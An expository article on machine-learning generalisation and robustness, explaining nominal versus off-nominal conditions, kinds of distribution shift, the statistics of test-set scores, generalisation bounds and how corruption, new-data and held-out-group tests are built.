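# Generalisation and stability of machine-learning models under nominal and off-nominal conditions

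## What do nominal, off-nominal, generalisation and stability mean?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Generalisation is how well the model performs on cases outside those examples. Developers usually measure it on data that resemble the training data, but people may then use the model in different conditions, such as when a car's camera runs into fog or a hospital buys a new scanner. Aerospace engineers have long distinguished ordinary ("nominal") operating conditions from unusual ("off-nominal") ones. Machine-learning researchers instead distinguish data that resemble the training data from data that do not. Treating these two distinctions as the same causes much confusion.

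### Training, loss and the held-out test

A model might, for example, label chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. It takes an image x and gives an output f(x), and the correct answer, or label, is y. The function f contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the common loss for classification, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

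The training distribution, p(x, y), is the probability distribution from which the examples came. One can think of it as the source behind the data set: this hospital, with these scanners and this mix of patients. Developers want to know the expected loss on new cases from that source,

R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy,

where L is the loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the probability of a wrong answer, and the expected accuracy is 1 − R(f).

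Nobody knows p, so developers have to estimate this integral. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual method. Developers randomly split the data into three parts that do not overlap. They fit the parameters on the training data and choose settings such as the learning rate on the validation data. They keep the test data out of both steps and use the average loss on it as the estimate of R(f). The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. If a model errs on 1% of its training images and 6% of its test images, its estimated generalisation gap is 5 percentage points.

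The recipe works because a random split gives test examples that are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The average test loss then approaches R(f) as the test set grows. If the users' data follow another distribution, q, the average test loss still approaches the risk under p, but the users face the risk under q. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, describe the i.i.d. assumption as implicit in the success of deep learning. Freiesleben and Grote point out that checking this assumption on high-dimensional data takes vast data sets and a lot of computation, so developers justify it mainly from what they know of the field.

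A random split also puts any flaw in the data into both the training and test sets. If clinicians wrote notes on the X-rays of sick patients, a model can score well by detecting the notes. The held-out test will not expose this, because the test images have the notes too.

### Nominal conditions and the operational design domain

Nominal conditions are the operating conditions that a system will usually encounter, according to its specification. Off-nominal conditions are rare, adverse, faulty or unforeseen. The terms come from systems engineering. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* has separate headings for them in its outline for describing a planned system. In its software guidance, NASA traces off-nominal behaviour to causes such as unpredicted sequences of events and out-of-range data values.

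The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a system should work. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, illustrate it with a flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. In their example, a learned component handles only the take-off part of the envelope. Its ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (the Mach number is true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train the model inside the component for them, so the model gets a smaller domain that starts at 0 feet. The component must keep cases below 0 feet away from the model.

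Kaakai and colleagues use "nominal" more narrowly, only for points in the interior of a domain. A point with exactly one parameter at its limit is an edge case, and a point at a vertex of the domain is a corner case. A point's category depends on which domain is considered. For example, Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case in the model's domain but a nominal point in the domain of the component around it.

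Off-nominal conditions can fall inside the ODD. For example, if a specification requires an aircraft to stay controllable after a sensor fails, that failure is an off-nominal condition within the domain. Specifications can also be wrong. A limit of Mach 0.4 may look sufficient but have to rise to Mach 0.5 once the component is used on heavy cargo aircraft, which often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off.

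### Two distinctions that people merge

The specification determines whether a condition is nominal or off-nominal, while the training data determine whether an input is in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD inputs are those that the training distribution does not produce, or produces in very different proportions. In-distribution and OOD inputs each occur under both nominal and off-nominal conditions.

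| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Nominal** | A take-off at Mach 0.2 from a runway at 2,000 feet, with many like it in the training data | A routine take-off from an airfield below sea level, which the specification allows and the training data lack |
| **Off-nominal** | Fog that a car seldom meets, but that its developers photographed thousands of times for training | A failed airspeed sensor whose false readings resemble nothing in the training data |

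More data can move a condition from the right-hand column to the left under the same specification, and a new specification can move it to the other row even if the model is unchanged. The below-sea-level take-off probably deserves the most suspicion, because a test set split off from the training data would contain no such case and nobody would think of the flight as unusual.

The term OOD needs some care because a stream of images can shift as a whole even when each image in it is in-distribution. A single foggy image is in-distribution for a model trained on thousands of them. But if fog appears in a fifth of the training images and only 1% of those seen while driving, the two distributions still differ, and the average score over the training mix will not match the average on the road.

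An ODD with too few parameters can hide the problem. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off domain that lists altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. In warmer air the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, so the model receives a pair of values that looks ordinary but is wrong for the flight in progress. Monitoring may well miss this, since both values lie within their limits.

### Kinds of distribution shift

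A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution p and the test or deployment distribution q. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Traffic grows, and a signal controller receives vehicle counts that its training data did not contain, an example from *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025).
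- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). In Sebastian Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI*, half of a spam filter's training mail is spam, against 10% of the mail it meets in use.
- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). A mail provider decides that newsletters now count as spam, so the same messages have different correct answers.

According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), concept shift is perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, because it changes p(y | x), which is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

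Moreno-Torres and colleagues found conflicting definitions of covariate shift in the literature, in one case within a single paper. They call label shift "prior probability shift" and confine it to problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Both Raschka and the transportation paper define label shift with p(y | x) held fixed, which cannot be right in general. Suppose that the word "prize" occurs in 40% of spam and 4% of other mail. When half of all mail is spam, a message with the word is spam with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. When 10% is spam, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.036), or 53%. So p(y | x) has changed, although the word is as common in spam and in other mail as before. If p(y | x) stayed fixed, the share of spam could change only through a change in p(x), which is covariate shift.

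Freiesleben and Grote's label-shift example has a similar problem. A model diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020, but by late 2022 the newer variants cause a dry cough or loss of smell less often. The distribution of symptoms given the disease has changed, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues would class as concept shift.

A shift can leave a model's score unchanged even though the model is no longer the best one for the data. In another of the 2012 paper's examples, a measurement x follows a normal distribution with variance 0.5, centred on 1.5 for one class and on −1.5 for the other. When the classes are equally common, the best boundary is x = 0, with a calculated error of about 1.7%. If the class centred on 1.5 grows to 80% of cases, the old boundary still has an error of 1.7%, so a test would show no degradation, the loss of performance between a nominal and an off-nominal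 test. But the best boundary is now about −0.23, with an error of 1.3%.

The textbook definitions fail in a more basic way when test inputs lie where the training distribution has no probability. Theorists usually measure concept shift as the average difference between the old and new correct answers over one set of inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this average can take any value once the two sets of inputs fail to overlap. If no training take-off happened at −1,000 feet, the training distribution does not determine an "old" answer for that altitude. They instead use optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. This pairs test inputs mostly with nearby training inputs, and their measure is the average difference in labels over the pairs. It is well defined and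 can be estimated from samples. However, if the correct answer varies with altitude, two paired take-offs at different altitudes will have different answers even when the rule relating altitude to the answer has not changed, and the measure counts this difference as concept shift.

Researchers on image models often use another pair of terms. Ye and colleagues start from features z that do not determine the label. A picture of an aeroplane shows an aeroplane whether the machine is parked or flying. Diversity shift comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two data sets:

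D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over the z for which p(z) q(z) = 0.

If all the training pictures show aeroplanes in flight and all the test pictures show them parked, D_div is 1, its maximum. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both data sets but go with different labels:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over the z for which p(z) q(z) ≠ 0.

The standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green in which the link between colour and label flips between training and test. If each colour covers half the images, and 90% of red digits are low numbers in training but only 10% are in the test, with the reverse for green, then D_cor is ½ × 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. D_div is 0 because no colour is new. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) treat diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in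 which the test data come from an unseen region but the process that generates them stays the same.

### Accuracy, generalisation, robustness and two kinds of stability

A model that answers "healthy" for every X-ray shows how the remaining terms differ. In a hospital where 5% of the images show pneumonia, its accuracy is 95%. Its generalisation gap is practically zero, because it does as well on new images as on its training images. Retraining it with a different random seed or slightly different data gives the same model, so its training is perfectly stable. Small changes to an image never alter the output, so the trained model is perfectly stable too. If an epidemic then raises the share of pneumonia to 30%, accuracy drops to 70%. The model is not robust, meaning that it can't keep its performance at an acceptable level when conditions change. It also missed every case of pneumonia from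 the start, which the other measures did not show. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning, likewise has separate objectives for generalisation, stability and robustness.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that the word "robust" means little on its own. Their definition has four parts: a target that should stay steady, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to consider and a tolerance. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in the domain, where d measures the change in T, do(M) = m means that someone sets M to the value m, and α is the tolerance. If the target is accuracy and the modifier is the make of X-ray machine, a model that scores 94% on the reference machine and 93%, 92% and 88% on three others is robust at a tolerance of 6 points but not at 3. It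 fails at 3 because of the machine with 88%, even if few hospitals own one, since the definition covers every machine in the domain.

The definition measures change but sets no minimum level of performance, so a model that is equally poor everywhere would satisfy it. Freiesleben and Grote address this by treating i.i.d. generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They also reject robustness to everything as a goal, since every model does badly on some distributions.

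Standards bodies divide the subject differently. A draft standard on neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), defines stability as invariant output under specified perturbations of the input, which is stability of the trained model. But the draft also recommends testing the stability of training by retraining a network with one example left out at a time, and it treats large swings in performance as a sign that the model is not robust.

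The draft, which may still change, also separates in-domain robustness from OOD robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and rare words borrowed from English fall under in-domain robustness because they occur within the intended use. Austrian German falls under OOD robustness, as does a shift from equal numbers of male and female speakers to 80% men. "Domain" here means the domain of intended use, regardless of the training data. If the developers had trained the recogniser on many recordings from Vienna, Austrian German would still be OOD in ISO's sense, though it would be in-distribution in the statistical sense.

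## How far can a nominal test score be trusted?

A held-out test estimates the expected loss R(f) from a finite sample. If the developers draw the test cases independently and fix the model before looking at the cases, the estimate is right on average, but any one score can be too high or too low. A model with a true error of 6% might make 52 mistakes on one set of 1,000 cases and 69 on the next.

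### What a test set of a given size can show

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far chance can move the score. If R̂ is the average loss on n independent test cases, and each loss lies between 0 and 1, then for any margin ε

P(|R̂ − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin for a confidence of 1 − δ, which is ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, ε = √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the measured error is 6%, the 95% interval for the true error is 4.6% to 7.4%. The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams each drew a test set this way, we would expect at least 95% of their intervals to contain the true error.

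The formula does not depend on the model, so it holds equally for a small decision tree and a network with a billion parameters. It is cautious because it has to cover true errors near 50%, where scores vary most. For an error near 6%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only about 0.5 points. With either formula, halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a Hoeffding margin of 0.1 points would take 1.8 million.

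The overall score is also much more precise than the score for any small group of cases. If 100 of the 10,000 test images show fog, Hoeffding's margin for the error in fog is 14 points. A nominal test can therefore give a precise estimate of the average error while leaving the error in a rare condition almost unknown, even if the training distribution includes that condition.

Safety engineers often need to show that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. No failures in 3,000 trials therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (The one-sided Hoeffding inequality would give a limit of 2.2% from the same result.) A single failure raises the limit to about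 4.7/n, so supporting the same 0.1% limit would require about 4,700 trials.

The rule makes very small failure rates impractical to demonstrate by testing. If a specification allowed one failure per billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously about 340 years. They would have to start again for each new version of the model.

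Engineers therefore also rely on other parts of the system. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, discusses combining a network's guarantees with runtime monitoring and with filters that track its outputs over time. How much a filter helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If a network misses an aircraft in 1% of images and its errors are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is one in a million. But consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses the aircraft in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

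### Bounds that use only the training data

Examples kept for testing can't be used for training, so theorists have looked for guarantees that need no test set. They can't apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the training error, because the training algorithm chose f for its low loss on those same examples. Instead, they can prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every function the algorithm might have chosen.

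Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis did this in 1971. Their measure of a model family's flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points (not in a row) into two classes in all eight ways, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. EASA, which asks applicants to state a generalisation bound, prints the VC bound on the generalisation gap G in this form, where d is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples:

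G < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

With a VC dimension of one million and one million examples, ln(2n/d) is ln 2, or 0.693, and the term in δ is negligible. The bound on the gap between training error and true error is therefore √0.693, or about 0.83. For a model with a training error of 5%, this guarantees only that the true error is at most 88%, while tossing a coin between two classes would give an expected error of 50%. The developers would need about 3.5 billion examples to reduce the bound to 5 percentage points.

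Researchers call a bound vacuous when it guarantees only what was already known, such as that the error is at most 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous results of classical bounds largely to the huge number of parameters in modern networks. A VC bound depends on every function the model family could have learned, including those that memorise random labels, and does not account for how simple the trained model is.

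Compression bounds do take account of it. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a code that describes each possible function in a string of bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. A function with a description of L bits gets a share δ · 2^(−L) of the permitted failure probability δ, and the shares then add up to at most δ. Applying the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each function with its own share gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

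R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where R̂(f) is now the training error. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state the bound in this form. If L is 0, meaning that there was nothing to choose, Hoeffding's inequality comes back.

The number of parameters affects the penalty only if it makes the model's description longer. With a million examples, a model with a million 32-bit parameters has a penalty of 3.3, which is vacuous. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces the penalty to 1.2, which is still vacuous. A 10,000-bit description of the same model would reduce it to 0.059, or about 6 percentage points.

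The more general framework is PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a prior, which is a probability distribution over functions. The penalty is larger the less probable the trained model was under that prior. Giving each function a probability of 2^(−L) leads back to a compression bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the bound depends only on this prior probability and the model's performance on the data, so developers may use any training procedure. Another family of bounds starts from the stability of training.

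### What the best bounds give for large networks

The tightest recent results come from models that need only a short description. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. They froze five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained a small add-on, called an adaptor, for each of four data sets. The frozen model does not depend on the new data, so it can be part of the decoder, and only the adaptor adds to L.

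Their shortest adaptors have as few as one adjustable number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each. The scale factors needed to decode them take another 512 bits if each layer has its own, but only 16 if all layers share one. Sharing therefore cuts the total from 576 bits to 80, which lowers the penalty from 50 points to 19 under the simple formula above with 792 examples. Lamb and colleagues use a somewhat tighter formula and add a few bits of overhead. Ordinary adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest data set, and their bounds were vacuous in every case, even with 300,567 examples.

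Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, compute a bound without compression. They divide the space of possible inputs into 200 regions and count how many training images fall in each. Their bound is the training error plus an allowance that depends on these counts. They applied it to 30 image classifiers, with up to 645 million parameters, that others had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The table compares two of these networks with a judge with 1 billion parameters from Lamb and colleagues. The ImageNet bounds in the table use randomly placed regions.

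| Model and data | Examples behind the bound | Error on test data | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B judge, Egida (Lamb and colleagues) | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| 1B judge, OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| 1B judge, Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| 1B judge, BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| ViT L/16 V1, ImageNet (Than and Phan) | 1,281,167 | 20.3% | 40.1% |
| RegNet Y 128GF e2e, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 11.8% | 42.2% |

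The BeaverTails result is good, with a guarantee only 1.3 points above the test error. But the compact adaptors used to obtain it had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than ordinary ones on that data set.

The ImageNet bounds are an advance because they cover networks that people use in practice, but they are a poor guide to which network is better. The allowance is 36.7 points for all 30 networks, so the bound ranks them purely by training error. The ViT has a training error of 3.5% and the RegNet 5.6%, so the ViT gets the better guarantee even though it makes far more errors on new images. Than and Phan present the computable bound as a certificate, not as an explanation of generalisation.

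They cut the allowance to about 26 points by using the ImageNet validation images to place the regions. The theorem requires the regions to be independent of both the training set and the trained network. If anyone used those validation images to choose a network's settings, that condition fails, so the looser figures in the table are safer.

For language models as a whole, Qiu and colleagues report the tightest generalisation bounds so far at the scale of a billion parameters. Their method encodes the training process instead of the parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a random seed, a stronger "teacher" model selects one, and the code records only that choice. The closer the two models' predictions are, the fewer bits this takes. Anyone with the initial student, the seed and the list of choices can repeat the training and get the same final student.

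For models trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the code takes roughly 1 bit per parameter. The resulting bound is tighter than the previous best method, rounding parameters to 4 bits, would give even if the rounding did no damage, and it gets tighter as the models grow. But the bound applies to the student, which only approximates the teacher, and it limits the average loss in predicting the next token. A developer can't use it to find out how often a chatbot gives a wrong medical answer.

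Aviation authorities have looked at whether such bounds could support an approval. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out for EASA. The consortium reviewed the available methods and listed misunderstanding of generalisation bounds among the pitfalls that can harm a system. It gave the example of measures based on norms, or the overall size of a network's weights. Some of these correlate negatively with generalisation, so an engineer who chose the network with the better value could end up with the one that generalises worse. Than and Phan add that bounds of this type are vacuous even for relatively small networks.

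In 2024, EASA's view was that bounds for large models are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It left open that sharper bounds might become usable, and meanwhile pointed to bounds computed on a large separate test set. The newer results weaken the first judgement, at least for small adaptors on large frozen models, but a separate test set is still useful. Lamb and colleagues compared their bounds with ones from held-out data. On the two smallest data sets, the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the examples, which is only 79 cases for Egida. On Aegis, 1% was enough. The difference is even greater for the ImageNet networks, because Hoeffding's margin for the 50,000 validation images is 0.6 points, provided nobody used those images to choose the network.

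### What spoils a test score

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during development. In the simplest case, the same example is in both the training and test sets. For safety-related applications, EASA says that the test set should share no data points with the training or validation data. Near-duplicates can satisfy that rule and still inflate the score. Two frames from the same second of video are different data points, but a network that has memorised one will probably get the other right. Suppose a tenth of the test images have a near-copy in the training set, and the model errs on 1% of these and 11% of the rest. The measured error is then 10%, but users will see 11% on new images.

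Developers can prevent much of this leakage by splitting the data by patient, flight or day instead of by image. They also have to split before any processing that learns from the data, such as choosing which measurements to keep. Leakage can also undermine a training-data bound. The certificates of Lamb and colleagues hold only if the frozen judge does not depend on the examples used for the certificate, so they would fail if the judge's makers had already trained it on those examples.

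Correlated test cases make a score less precise than the number of cases suggests, even if they don't bias it. If a test set has m cases from each flight, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two cases from the same flight, the n cases carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 images from each of 100 flights and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 images are equivalent to about 198 independent ones. At a measured error of 6%, the margin from the normal approximation grows from 0.5 points to 3.3. The rule of three also assumes independent trials, so 3,000 failure-free frames from one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

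Repeated use of one test set is harder to avoid, because developers want to know whether a change has helped. Suppose a team tests 100 models on the same 1,000 cases, and all of them have a true error of 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the lowest measured error will average about 7.6% by luck. Mistakes usually overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but the lowest measured error still understates the true error.

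Lamb and colleagues trained and compressed their 1-billion-parameter judge in nine configurations. They then compared the test errors of configurations chosen without using the test data with the lowest test error among the nine. On Egida, the configuration that did best on separate validation data had a test error of 16.8%, while the lowest was 15.3%. The figures were 17.0% and 16.4% on OpenAI Moderation, 28.4% and 26.8% on Aegis, and 21.5% and 21.3% on BeaverTails. A team that reported the best test result each time would have claimed an average error of 20.0% instead of 20.9%. Some of that difference may be real, since validation data can miss a better configuration, but we can't tell from the test scores alone how much is due to luck.

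If the team fixes all its models before the test, it can correct for testing several of them by replacing ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's margin with ln(2k/δ), where k is the number of models. For 100 models and 10,000 cases, the margin rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points and then holds for all the models at once, including the one with the best score. The correction doesn't cover a team that looks at the scores, designs a new model in response and tests again, because the later models then depend on the test data. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on one test set may invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully. EASA notes that a team that goes back to change the data or the training after a disappointing test may need a new, independent test set.

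### The assumption behind every guarantee

Even a clean, large and unused test set supports claims only about the distribution it came from. Suppose a car's vision system errs on 2% of clear images and 22% of foggy ones, and a fifth of the 10,000 test images show fog. The expected test error is 6%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 points. In a valley where 60% of images show fog, the same system's expected error is 14%. The margin does not cover this increase because it applies only to the test set's mix of weather.

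The same condition applies to the VC, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds above. Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates lapse if the model being judged, its settings, its system prompt or the mix of user questions changes. Some bounds allow for a shift in the data, but they need information about how the new data differ from the old.

The condition is difficult to check in advance. Developers can use standard statistical tests to compare the distributions of simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, but EASA warns that this may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools it tried could isolate even some of these factors, and experts had to interpret all the results carefully.

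## How is an off-nominal test built and scored?

Developers need a second test to find out how a model performs in fog or in a new hospital. They must collect cases from the unusual conditions with correct answers, check that these cases differ from the training data, and compare the model's score on them with its nominal score.

ISO's draft standard on neural networks describes two kinds of data for comparing nominal and off-nominal conditions. One consists of pairs that differ only in the condition of interest, such as the same street with and without fog. The other consists of two separate data sets, which can differ in size and source as long as that condition is the main difference between them. Developers get off-nominal cases mainly by corrupting existing data, collecting new data, holding out whole groups or later dates, or varying physical parameters.

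### Synthetic corruption and ImageNet-C

The easiest way to build an off-nominal test is to take images that are already labelled and use a program to add noise, blur or artificial fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern with a test called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the set. Under the test's rules, developers should not train on these corruptions, but they can tune their models on four extra ones, such as spatter from rain or mud on the lens. The rule matters because earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle others.

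Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E_{s,c} is a network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}^AlexNet.

The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet has an mCE of 100, and lower is better. The relative form first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

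Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_{s,c}^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet).

Suppose AlexNet's average error over the five levels of fog is 80% and a newer network's is 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%. But if the two networks' errors on clean images are 43.5% and 23.9%, fog adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's error and 38.1 points to the newer network's, so the relative corruption error is 38.1/36.5, or 104%. The published results follow the same pattern.

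| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50, from 2015, did much better than AlexNet on corrupted images, but mostly because it did better on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption itself had barely changed between the two. This slightly understates ResNet-50's improvement, because AlexNet starts at 56.5% accuracy and can't lose more than that, while ResNet-50 has 76.1 points to lose. The DenseNet result is more informative, because DenseNet makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but still has a lower corruption error.

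The mCE is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't estimate the error rate in any real deployment. It gives frost and motion blur equal weight, however often each affects a particular camera's images. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also makes an extra mistake count for more under the corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

The main strength of a synthetic test is that the underlying picture and its label stay the same, so any change in the model's answer comes from the corruption. Developers can also plot accuracy against severity to see whether it declines gradually or drops sharply at some level. However, ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time, while ISO's draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations. Fifteen corruption types make 105 pairs, and with five severities each, testing every pair would take 2,625 versions of the data set instead of 75.

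Artificial fog is also added to a photograph taken on a clear day, whereas on a truly foggy road drivers have switched on their headlights and the asphalt may be wet. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes more generally that real shifts, such as a change in the weather, often cannot be described as simple image perturbations. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

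### Why ImageNet-C has aged

A corruption test can also stop being out-of-distribution. Networks in 2019 were mostly trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but many later ones were trained on huge web collections, where blurred and badly compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar corruptions.

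Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours, another covers it with patches of other images, and a third redraws it as bent vertical lines. The others add geometric shapes, glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The test has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat", with five levels of distortion. At the highest level, either people or a standard vision network can only guess.

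Because Li and colleagues set the levels this way, a model's average accuracy on LAION-C does little to predict its performance in any real environment. But the test separates models well. The standard deviation of accuracy across nine models trained on LAION data was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 points on other common OOD tests.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory across 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. In similar comparisons a few years earlier, people had been far ahead. The two chat models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so current models may not have the same difficulties with LAION-C. Newer models may also have trained on the images, which have been public since 2025. Li and colleagues ask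 developers not to train on them, but the images could still end up in training data collected from the web.

### Collecting new data

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test uses unmodified images. Their examples include ImageNetV2, a new set of test images collected by following the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in a variety of scenes.

The strongest argument for collecting new data is that it can contain changes nobody thought to simulate. Collecting it takes a lot of work because people have to find and label every case. A drop in performance is also hard to explain when the lighting, the background and the camera have all changed together.

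The two test sets also need comparable labels. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues measured nominal accuracy only on ImageNet images from those classes. Otherwise, a model might seem to degrade because the new test contained harder objects.

A model's score also depends on how the test images were selected. For ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded labelled images from Flickr and other sites and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among better networks. A low score on such a test partly reflects which network was used to filter the images, so it is a poor estimate of how often a model fails on pictures from Flickr.

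### Holding out groups and later dates

Developers can often build a test from data they already have. If their X-rays come from five hospitals, they can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating the process so that each hospital is held out once. The labels already exist, and the test resembles using the model at a new hospital.

Researchers in other fields split their data differently. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) uses tests that leave one chemical element, one period or group of the periodic table, or one type of structure out of the training data. In the wildlife task of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten data sets with real-world shifts, the training, validation and test photographs come from separate sets of automatic cameras. The separate validation cameras matter because the model settings that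 work best on familiar cameras may not suit new ones.

A held-out group may not differ much from the training groups. Nickel sits between cobalt and copper in the periodic table, so nickel compounds may be an easy test for a materials model trained on compounds of the other two. The available groups can also be unrepresentative. Hospitals that contribute to research data sets probably have better equipment and records than many that don't, so even the worst result among five of them may overstate how well a model would do elsewhere.

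Choosing which data sets to publish can introduce another bias. *WILDS* selected data sets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance and left out others in which it did not. The collection is therefore good for studying large drops, but it can't show how often moving to a new site causes one.

Splitting by time means training a model on older data, such as a bank's loans up to 2022, and testing it on newer data, such as the bank's loans from 2023. This matches deployment, where a model works on data newer than its training data. It also prevents the leakage that a random split would cause by putting loans from the same month in both the training and test sets.

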